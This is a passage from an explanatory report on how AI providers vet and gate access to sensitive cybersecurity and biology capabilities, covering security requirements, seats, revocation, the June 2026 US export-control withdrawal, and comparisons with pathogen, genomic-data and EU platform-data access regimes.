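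Individuals can't use this system. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says it is open to eligible organisations and that filling in the form doesn't guarantee access. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reports that the June rule still applies to customers without an enterprise account. In early December Anthropic still listed customer-held storage as a future option for the cyber programme. In the meantime, organisations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos could use the programme's models with zero data retention for internal work.

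An independent researcher with confidential material therefore has to keep it out of the prompt. A researcher studying a software flaw may be able to reproduce it in a small test program that contains none of the original code. This is harder with patient data, because people can sometimes identify patients even after their names are removed. A researcher could instead run an open-weight model on their own computer, but would lose the stronger model's help.

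OpenAI has a similar system, Private Safety Processing (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 19 August 2026). It looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Customers who combine it with zero data retention must set up storage they control. OpenAI generally requires this system for API projects that use its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, with zero data retention.

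### Security duties and the lone researcher

Anthropic's security requirements become stricter with each tier. OpenAI also adds requirements for Daybreak Red and GPT-6 Cyber. Only organisations can apply for the higher tiers, so the last column of this table is mainly relevant to one-person firms at those tiers.

| Requirement | Where it applies | Could one person meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | All Anthropic tiers; it must resist phishing in the higher tiers now, and in Defense Access from 15 December 2026 | Yes |
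| API keys replaced at least every seven days | Defense Access until 15 December 2026 | Yes |
| No long-lived API keys | Defense Access from 15 December 2026; the higher tiers already | Yes, with some setup |
| Accounts on the company's domain | Red Team and Specialized Access | Yes, by buying a domain |
| Devices the organisation controls | Red Team and Specialized Access | Yes, but the owner and user are the same person |
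| Outbound network controls | Red Team and Specialized Access | Yes, with technical skill |
| Background checks | Red Team and Specialized Access | Possibly, by paying an outside firm |
| Single sign-on | Specialized Access; Daybreak Red | Possible, but built for organisations |
| Managed devices with malware protection | Specialized Access | Possible, but built for organisations |
| Approved internet addresses only | GPT-6 Cyber's API, by default | Yes, with a fixed address |

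An API key is a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password, and anyone who copies it can use it. Replacing the key every week limits how long a stolen copy works. Anthropic recommends going further with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through an account it already has, for example on GitHub, and receives a credential that soon expires. *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* presents this as suitable even for a two-person startup. Someone who uses Claude only through the chat app has no API keys to protect.

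Anthropic's rules on keys in the higher tiers are inconsistent. In its application checklist, it asks organisations to replace them weekly, but in its setup instructions, it requires customers on its developer platform to turn them off. An applicant should plan for the stricter rule.

Outbound network controls limit which outside systems a computer can contact. They matter when an AI agent is testing an exploit, because without them a mistake could send the attack to a stranger's server. A security researcher can set these limits at home with a firewall, but a university laboratory may find it harder because it often has to ask a central IT department to change the network.

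Background checks and organisation-controlled devices depend on a second person. An employer can check a new tester's history and lock the tester's laptop if something goes wrong. A self-employed researcher can buy a background report and security software, but nobody else would notice if they switched the software off. Anthropic asks organisations to attest to these controls, but an attestation provides less assurance when the person signing it is the only person it covers.

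For Daybreak Blue, OpenAI requires individuals to keep the hardware key they registered when they enrolled. Organisations follow a separate process, and must enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red. Staff then sign in through their employer's system, so the employer can close one account to cut off someone who leaves.

### Seats and administrators

After an organisation is approved, an administrator usually still has to turn on access for its members. On Anthropic's developer platform, an administrator creates a separate workspace, adds the people who need access, and turns the programme on there. The default workspace doesn't qualify. Anthropic marks any workspace that fails a security requirement and lists what to fix. On an Enterprise plan, the administrator creates a custom role instead and assigns groups of users to it.

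Only an owner of the OpenAI workspace or API organisation can switch on Daybreak, so a principal investigator who owns only their laboratory's API project cannot.

Administrators count towards the user limit in Anthropic's higher tiers. An organisation with eight administrators therefore has 67 of its 75 Red Team seats left for testers, or 17 of 25 under Specialized Access. Going over the limit suspends every workspace. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the limit covers the whole organisation, so presumably no single workspace is responsible for the excess.

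This could interrupt work for reasons unrelated to security. If a university has filled all its seats and then makes a finance officer an administrator, its penetration testers could lose access in the middle of a test. A university should therefore remove administrators who don't need the role and leave a few seats empty.

Administrators choose which students and postdocs on the approved team get a seat, and everyone given one must meet the tier's security requirements. Students who are left out aren't supposed to apply separately, so they have to take it up with the university.

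### Work for outside clients

Both companies approve access for the customer's own security work. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product that an organisation offers to clients, and it can remove organisations that don't get it. In early December 2026 it distinguished three kinds:

- **Managed service.** The organisation's staff use Claude and give the client a finished report or patched code. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications.
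- **Constrained product.** Clients use a tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic began taking applications for these after October, but only for defensive work under Defense Access and with data retention on.
- **Unconstrained product.** This covers everything else, such as a tool that lets clients write their own prompts. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications.

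Anthropic aims to decide on the first two in about a week. The applicant must name a security contact and a company officer who signs off, which suits a firm better than a freelancer. A company can't bring in outside testers under its own approval, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply.

These rules are less clear for universities. A laboratory that scans a hospital's software for a fee is plainly serving a client. If the hospital is a research partner and no money changes hands, the laboratory could argue that it has no client, but the systems still don't belong to the university. The laboratory would be wise to ask Anthropic first, because the whole team could lose access if it guesses wrong.

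OpenAI bans Daybreak users from reselling access, sharing it with outsiders or building it into a product for customers. It directs firms that want to serve clients to a separate partner programme.

### How access ends

In December Anthropic reserved the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw program access at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its October rules were broader, with no such condition on reviewing, narrowing or withdrawing a grant. Users now have some reassurance that Anthropic needs a reason, but Anthropic still decides whether a violation has occurred. The rules include no promise of a warning or a hearing.

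A rejected applicant keeps any lower tier that Anthropic has approved. Anthropic advises applicants to reapply with stronger evidence after the seven-day wait, but this helps only if they know what was missing. In October it published general reasons for refusing organisations, such as having a main business outside defence or mainly serving military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It doesn't commit to telling each applicant which reason applied. Its programme rules describe no appeal, although it reviews failed identity checks.

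People can also lose access without misusing anything. OpenAI can remove an individual's approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security, no longer have a qualifying hardware key, or leave an eligible paid plan. They keep their ChatGPT account and old conversations. But fixing the problem doesn't automatically restore access to Daybreak, and someone who lost access for account security reasons must repeat the identity check. OpenAI then reviews the new application and may not approve it.

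In the forum thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reports that OpenAI emailed them on 7 July 2026 to say it had removed their access only because they no longer had an eligible plan. The user says they bought a Pro subscription and tried several times to verify again, but the page neither approved nor rejected them. The email had told them to contact support about errors, but support said it couldn't override the result.

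In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes applying as an individual for personal research. Anthropic had immediately approved the researcher for its programme. OpenAI rejected them even though the identity check appeared to succeed, while a colleague on the same team got in after trying several devices. This suggests a technical fault, although OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't disclose. OpenAI's representative replied that the programme allowed no retries or appeals at that time, but later agreed to keep investigating the case through a support ticket. By November OpenAI let applicants retry if the verification page offered another attempt.

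An organisation with an account manager is in a better position than an individual because it can ask someone who knows its contract. OpenAI tells organisations to send their account team a correction request if their eligibility looks wrong or an expected setting is missing. Organisations can also discuss data retention with OpenAI before they start. Anthropic's account teams can help a customer that was approved under the wrong account or wants a retention exemption on Amazon Bedrock. Neither company promises that an account manager can reverse a refusal. Individuals have to rely on OpenAI's support staff, who can't overrule a decision.

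## Nationality, export controls and government review

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreigners, so it turned the models off for everyone, including customers who had met all of its conditions. Since then, the government has helped decide who gets some of the strongest models and when. US federal law still doesn't appear to require providers to verify the people who use sensitive capabilities.

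### The withdrawal of June 2026

On the evening of Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered the company's foreign employees.

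Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes the company as saying it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic disabled both models for all users that night and left its weaker models running.

The government acted after learning of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reportedly found. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws it exposed were minor, and Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find them. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort and that the government had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. The government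 didn't publish its technical evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge how serious the danger was.

Anthropic would have struggled to separate its users by nationality even with more time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people registered with an email address and a form that didn't ask for nationality, and that anyone can disguise their location with a virtual private network. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at organisations Anthropic had vetted. Anthropic still had to withdraw it, because vetting an organisation doesn't reveal the citizenship of everyone who works there.

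The photo ID checks that Anthropic now uses would solve only part of this problem. A foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent resident of the United States, whom export rules treat like a citizen. An American driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship, yet Anthropic accepts either document. For a team, it may check only the ID of the person who applies. To exclude only foreigners, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's immigration status, and even then a permitted user could have passed the answers on to others.

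On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

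Mythos 5 remained restricted after the licence requirement ended. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic agreed to limit access to approved US organisations, look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. These terms don't include checking users' nationality. Techzine speculated in June that Anthropic had added identity checks to its privacy policy to bring the models back, but Fable 5 returned a week before the new policy took effect.

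### The deemed-export rule

Under US export controls, a company or university can export technology without sending it abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Its *Deemed Exports* explains that if someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's country. For example, a professor in Ohio who shows controlled design documents to a Brazilian postdoc has exported them to Brazil and may need a licence.

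The rule doesn't cover US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals", a legal category for certain people under US protection. *Deemed exports*, a second guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security, says that if someone has two foreign nationalities, the one they obtained most recently normally counts.

Lutnick applied this rule to model access by expressly including any "deemed export" of Mythos or Fable in his licence requirement. He sent the requirement in an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often uses such letters to stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one this broadly.

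Lawyers doubt that the rule reaches this far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several problems:

- **Remote access.** A person who types a question into Claude receives an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers or those of a cloud company. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands.
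- **The meaning of "technology".** The rules define it as information required to develop, produce or use some item. Lutnick didn't say which item the models were required for.
- **The countries concerned.** Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but required a licence for every foreigner in the world.

The regulation's wording adds to the doubt. The text in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* covers technology and source code "but not object code", the form of a program that a computer runs. A Claude user receives neither the source code nor the object code for Claude itself.

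The government's case is stronger on the facts than on the law. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials feared that military intelligence users in China or Russia would get the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give this fear a factual basis. It also suggests that BIS may have meant to cover only those abilities, not AI models in general.

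Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick didn't concede that it had when he lifted the controls. He wrote in the notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that a licence was "no longer required", including for deemed exports.

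### A laboratory with international students

Since 30 June 2026, a laboratory hasn't needed an export licence to let a foreign student use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. If the government issued a similar order and the provider kept the model running for Americans, the laboratory would have to sort its members by immigration status. A Canadian student on a visa would lose access, while a Canadian with a green card could keep it, even if both worked on the same project.

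The laboratory would also have to check for indirect access, not just individual accounts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee might reach a controlled model through an internal tool or an automated agent. For example, a postdoc might have written a script that sends the group's code to Claude for review every night. If a foreign student adds code to that project and reads the results, removing the student's login wouldn't cut off their access to the model.

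Universities often rely on the exemption for fundamental research, which covers results that researchers ordinarily publish. But Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* cautions that the exemption doesn't automatically cover controlled software or a supplier's proprietary technology used in the research. If a model counted as controlled technology, a group that published all its findings might still need a licence to let a foreign student use it. Stony Brook tells researchers who are unsure about such access to ask its research security office first.

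The exemption of 26 June covered the foreign "employees" of approved organisations. A similar exemption might not cover every student or researcher at a university. Universities usually employ their postdocs, but a doctoral student on a fellowship or a visiting researcher may not be an employee. An approved university should ask whether these people count as employees before giving them access.

### How the government takes part in admission

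The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for Specialized Access, the top tier of its cybersecurity programme, but the published rules don't mention government review for the lower tiers. Anthropic is also working with officials to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic doesn't say what the government checks or who decides if the two disagree, so an applicant may not learn that Anthropic was willing to admit it but the government objected.

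The government's role in biology access is less clear. Anthropic worked with the government to establish its life-science programme, but its November page on Claude Mythos 5.2, which invites researchers to apply, does not mention government review. Officials may only have helped to design the programme, or they may also review each applicant.

The government can also influence who gets a model before its public release. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The steps, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes them, are roughly these:

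1. Agencies use classified tests to measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access up to 30 days before release.
4. The developer may also give selected operators of critical infrastructure early access. It works with officials to choose these "trusted partners".

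On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. In the meantime, people outside the group couldn't get access by passing an identity check. The framework will probably also exclude independent researchers from early access, since they don't operate critical infrastructure such as power grids or banks.

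### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without calling it one. He points to the combined effect of several steps: the government sets the standards for new models, decides who may have them early, and tells companies when they can release them to the public. Companies can refuse in theory, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a similar argument in June, calling the system "de facto involuntary".

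In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) objects most to the framework's secrecy. Agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration didn't publish it. Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models it covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments. Conner also argues that without public rules, an administration could give one political party early access and deny it to the other. Conner accepts some government control and grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

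The administration says the framework is voluntary. Trump's order states that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the June letter before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need formal approval from other departments. He also said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

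Kessler's testimony supports Conner's case in one respect. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer ignores the voluntary route, and that companies now know this. A company can decline a review but risks losing its product if it does, so the review is not fully voluntary. Cooperating may not protect a company either. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release before the June order.

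The comparison with licensing is imperfect because a formal licensing system would normally have published criteria and a way to challenge a refusal, and this one has neither. The Atlantic Council wants the government to publish its criteria, give a notice period and set up an appeal process. It also proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing them. These changes would make users less likely to lose access suddenly, but they wouldn't give a rejected applicant a right to use a restricted model.

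### Country and customer criteria

Providers also have their own criteria for countries and customers. Anthropic gives the fullest account, in the October rules for its Cyber Verification Program. Besides the nature of an organisation's work and whether it can verify the organisation, it considers:

- **Legal and regulatory environment.** Anthropic looks at the laws and rules under which the organisation operates.
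- **Diversion.** Someone might pass the model's capabilities to people whom Anthropic hasn't approved.
- **Compelled access.** A government might force the organisation to let it use the model.
- **Military, intelligence and police clients.** Anthropic takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that primarily serve them, because capabilities are more likely to be passed on or put to another use.

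Anthropic doesn't list the countries that fail these tests or say how it weighs the factors. An honest university might be refused because the law in its country lets intelligence services demand its cooperation. A laboratory that works mostly for a defence ministry may also face closer scrutiny, even if its project is purely defensive.

These criteria concern the organisation, whereas the June order concerned the individual. Anthropic doesn't mention the nationality of an approved organisation's members. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university could therefore qualify for a seat under the published criteria, but would have been barred under Lutnick's letter.

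OpenAI publishes less about how it judges countries. It limits Daybreak for individuals to supported regions and screens organisations for compliance risks. It offered GPT-Rosalind only to US customers until September 2026.

### Whether the law requires providers to verify users

As of early December 2026, no US federal law appears to require an AI provider to verify someone's identity before unblocking cybersecurity or biology work. Banks have to check their customers under the Bank Secrecy Act, but R Street notes that this law doesn't apply to AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted the practice without being legally required to. The June order came closest to creating a legal requirement, because Anthropic would have had to identify its American users to keep serving them.

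BIS could create a similar duty again. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control based on technical thresholds, so that all developers would know in advance which models concern the government. Providers of those models might then need to check nationality, depending on how BIS wrote the rule.

Several bills pending in Congress come near the subject:

| Bill | What it would do | Last reported stage | Would it require checks for sensitive capabilities? |
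|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items | Passed by the House, 369–22, in January 2026; then in a Senate committee | Not directly, but BIS could use the power to restrict foreign users |
| GUARD Act | Require age checks for chatbot users | Approved by a Senate committee, 22–0, around 1 May 2026 | No, only age checks |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and transparency reports from large developers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Not among its reported main provisions |
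| Great American AI Act | Require published risk frameworks and independent audits | Draft | Not among its reported main provisions |

The Remote Access Security Act matters most here. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill responds to foreign adversaries using controlled technology through cloud services. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* adds that the bill could affect how BIS interprets its powers over AI models. If the bill became law, the government would have a firmer legal basis for an order like Lutnick's. But it also weakens the case for the June order, because Congress would have little reason to grant BIS a power it already had.

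The GUARD Act would affect far more people because, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*, it would apply to any AI system that answers open-ended questions. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* say this would burden adults as well as children. An age check wouldn't help a provider decide whether someone should have a cybersecurity tool, because it doesn't show that the person has the skill or permission to use it.

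The FRONTIER Act could encourage identity verification indirectly. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines "catastrophic risk" to include a model helping someone develop a biological or cyber weapon. A developer could cite its identity checks as one way of reducing that risk. Auditors might then ask how well the checks work, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published error rates for theirs.

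## How older systems choose between institutions and people

Governments and research funders already restrict access to dangerous pathogens, people's genomes and the internal data of social media companies. In each case they had to decide whether to trust an institution, a person or both. All four systems described below require at least one named researcher to answer for the work. Only registered access, a lighter system for genomic and health data, can in principle admit someone without an institution.

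| System | Who applies | Who signs | What gets checked | How a trainee gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US select agents | An institution | Its responsible official | The site, by inspection; each person, by the FBI | The institution lists them and they pass the FBI check |
| NIH genomic data | A senior investigator | The investigator and an institutional official | The investigator's position and the planned use | Through a supervisor's approval |
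| EU Article 40, non-public data | A researcher or team | The researcher, often with a letter from the institution | Each person's affiliation and independence; the project's safeguards | By proving employment or another legal tie |
| Registered access | A person | That person | Identity and status as a researcher | Someone vouches for them |

### Dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program, the strictest of the four systems, decides who in the United States may hold "select agents". These are pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or plants, such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin.

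An institution applies by listing its facilities, the agents it wants, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate. At the end of 2024 the program had 230 registered institutions, 36% of them academic. The program classifies institutions as universities, companies, nonprofits, federal bodies, or state or local bodies, and has no category for a person working alone.

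The FBI then checks each person on the institution's list. A doctoral student who is new to this work fills in an FBI form and posts it with two fingerprint cards. The FBI searches electronic records for legal grounds to exclude the student, such as a serious conviction, unlawful drug use or unlawful presence in the country. US law also excludes citizens of countries that the government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. A successful check is valid for three years.

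Access is always tied to a particular institution, so the student can't obtain this clearance before finding a laboratory. But one current check can support access at several institutions, which helps guest researchers. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held 9,225 access approvals between them.

The program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions and three used drugs illegally. Four of those refused appealed, and none succeeded. The check excludes few of the people institutions nominate, perhaps because they don't nominate people who would fail. The figures can't show how many people with bad intentions passed, since a records check finds only what is already on record.

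New institutions can wait years for approval. The program considered 15 new registrations in 2024, only three of which it had received that year. It approved seven, including one received in 2019, and six were still under review in December. Registered institutions also need permission to change their work, so a postdoc who wants to move to a different virus may have to wait for an amendment. In 2024 the program approved 126 new work objectives and 551 changes to existing ones or their attachments. OpenAI's biology form similarly requires users to stick to the approved project.

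Institutions reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. One lost item was later found, and the other eight cases resulted from poor record-keeping. There were also 273 releases, in which someone may have been exposed or an agent escaped the main containment, but nobody fell ill. Registered institutions accounted for 83 of the releases. The rest came from unregistered laboratories, such as those that test patients' samples and may not know at first what a sample contains.

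The worst institutional failure was an accident. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that a US military laboratory had sent live anthrax bacteria to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years. Its staff thought they had killed the bacteria first. No background check would have caught this, because the staff were who they said they were and meant no harm.

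The Scientist's *Report Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* describes a later GAO investigation that found flaws in approved laboratories' safety measures and a lack of independent oversight. The two government departments that run the program also operate laboratories it regulates. Anthropic is in a comparable position when it vets outside biologists, since it has biologists of its own.

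### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In 2010 the Department of Justice closed the case and concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. Ivins, a microbiologist, had worked at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland since 1980 and was responsible for the flask to which investigators traced the spores.

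No court tested this conclusion, because Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors brought charges. The scientific evidence is also weaker than the Department suggested. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins' flask being the source but didn't prove it. The Department's case therefore also depends on circumstantial evidence, such as Ivins' unusual late hours in the laboratory before the mailings.

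A separate panel, mostly psychiatrists, examined how the Army had vetted Ivins. It reported in 2011 that Ivins had a long history of serious psychological problems, which should have ruled out a security clearance. The Army could have learned much of this before 2001, but didn't follow up on the signs it had.

If the Department is right, a government employer, a secure building and a security clearance all failed to stop a skilled insider. The case is good evidence that an institution's backing doesn't show that someone means no harm. It is much weaker evidence that institutional vetting is useless, since the panel criticised the Army for doing it badly. It also doesn't suggest that unaffiliated people are safer to admit. It is a single case, and nobody knows how many other insiders employers have spotted in time.

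The case also casts doubt on the FBI check. Before the attacks, federal rules mainly covered laboratories that shipped or received these agents. Congress then extended the rules to everyone who holds such agents, and checks on individuals began in 2003. Ivins kept working with dangerous pathogens until late 2007, so he evidently passed the new check. The check covers mental health only where there is a formal legal finding, and such a finding was the reason for just one of the 18 refusals in 2024.

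Rules from 2012 made institutions that hold any of the most dangerous agents responsible for assessing whether each person is suitable before granting access, and for continuing to assess them afterwards. The rules applied to 119 of the 230 institutions in 2024. A supervisor who sees someone every day may notice threats, erratic behaviour or unexplained night work that would not appear in a criminal record, but a researcher who works alone has no supervisor or colleague to notice them.

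### Genomic data at the NIH

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, controls access to genetic and health data from study participants. The data don't include names, but a genome can still identify its owner or reveal a disease risk. In 2008 the NIH withdrew summary statistics from public view after researchers showed that they could use such statistics to tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a pooled sample.

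To get individual records from dbGaP, the NIH's main database of this kind, a laboratory goes through these steps:

1. An investigator describes the project and says which datasets it needs.
2. A signing official, who can commit the institution legally, co-signs the request. The investigator also names someone responsible for IT security.
3. An NIH committee checks whether the project fits what the participants consented to. Someone who gave DNA for diabetes research may not have agreed to a study of intelligence.
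4. The investigator reports on progress each year and asks for renewal.

The NIH accepts data requests only from permanent employees at the level of a tenure-track professor or senior scientist, and its instructions bar graduate students and postdocs from submitting them. Trainees can use the data with a supervisor's approval, so access is easy for those in a laboratory that already has it. But a postdoc with an independent idea needs a senior colleague to take it on, and a postdoc who moves to another university must start again through someone there. A collaborator at a second university needs a separate request signed by that university.

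Paltoo and colleagues (2014), writing in *Nature Genetics*, counted 2,221 investigators who had received access in this way to data from 304 studies, and 924 resulting publications. The number of people who used the data must be higher, since each investigator could have several trainees.

Senior, affiliated people, whom the system treats as trustworthy, committed some of the known violations. In 2009 the journal *PNAS* retracted a paper by a Yale team that had published results from NIH addiction data before an embargo ended. In 2022 Cleveland State University dismissed a tenured professor after the NIH found that he had broken its terms on controlled data, which he had used in research on race and intelligence. His position had helped him get the data, but it also meant that the university could dismiss him, a penalty that no database operator could impose on a stranger.

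The NIH has since tightened its requirements for institutions. Since January 2025, new and renewing users have had to attest that the systems holding the data meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. This is demanding for a small laboratory without a central computing service. In April 2025, the NIH cut off access for institutions located in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The rule depends on the institution's location, so a Chinese doctoral student in Michigan can still work with the data. Anthropic's criteria for cybersecurity access also concern the organisation.

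### Platform data under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. For non-public data, such as which posts an algorithm showed to whom, researchers must belong to a research organisation and pass a regulator's vetting. For public data, they need no affiliation, and the platform vets them. Both routes have worked poorly so far, for different reasons.

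#### Non-public data

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect in late October 2025, sets the rules for the first route. Only a "natural person" can apply, either individually or for a group. But everyone named in the application must prove a tie to a research organisation, through an employment contract or "any other form of legal association". A doctoral student with an employment contract qualifies, but one on a stipend would need another document showing a legal tie, and an independent researcher can't qualify.

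Each person also declares that they have no commercial interest in the project and promises to publish the results free of charge. The organisation doesn't have to sign the application, but it can provide a letter confirming that the researchers have secure facilities. Without such support, they would struggle to show that the data will be safe. The regulator has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons.

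One of the first teams to apply described its rejection in *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026). The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer at two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on how paid political content spread during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of them had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, and the team applied on the day the portal opened. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator responsible for TikTok rejected the application on five of seven criteria.

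All three worked at universities, but they had failed even to prove their affiliation because they had sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator doesn't use. Coimisiún na Meán's guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, says the regulator considers applications and supporting documents only in English or Irish. The other failures concerned commercial independence, data security, the amount of data requested and the plans for publication.

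Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had been wrong to treat the application like a grant proposal, which a researcher writes with some help from the university. They now call it "an institutional application with a researcher’s face" and advise others to involve data protection, security and legal staff from the start. They add that few researchers have easy access to all these people. A doctoral student would have even less, so being allowed to apply may mean little in practice. Teams from several universities also need contracts between them that settle who is liable for a leak.

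The team's experience was typical of the first year. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained access, although a Commission official said the process was improving. By mid-September, the system had been open for nearly 11 months. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a conference talk by the data specialist Katrin Weller, reported that there was still no approval at that point.

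Article 40 has led to no approvals, so it provides no evidence about whether affiliated researchers handle sensitive data well. It does suggest that requiring an affiliation barely reduces the work of vetting. Regulators still examine each project closely, and Bruns describes several rounds of questions before they consider approval. Researchers must meet the ISO 27001 security standard and file a separate application for each platform. The regulator can also end access if someone no longer meets the conditions, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. A student who graduates or a postdoc whose contract runs out could therefore lose access in the middle of a project.

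#### Public data

For public data, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list four conditions: independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, adequate data security, and a request limited to what the research needs. Staff of nonprofit groups can qualify. *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, reports that the European Commission rejected attempts by the platform X to make access depend on institutional affiliation or being located in the EU. The Commission also treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay.

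Dropping the affiliation rule didn't secure access for researchers, because X still decided which requests to accept. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7% of their requests. Secrecy can't explain the low acceptance rate, because anyone could buy equivalent data from X for $5,000 a month without being a researcher (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

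Researchers could at least appeal to someone other than X. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, sued in Berlin, and in February 2026 the court ordered X to give it access ahead of the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue. In July the Commission accepted X's promise to provide free access and faster vetting. Samuel (2026) is cautious about that promise in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, because a tracker of researchers' applications showed that X hadn't directly granted any of them. The tracker includes only cases that researchers chose to share, which may be why its figure is even lower than the Commission's.

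### Registered access and researcher passports

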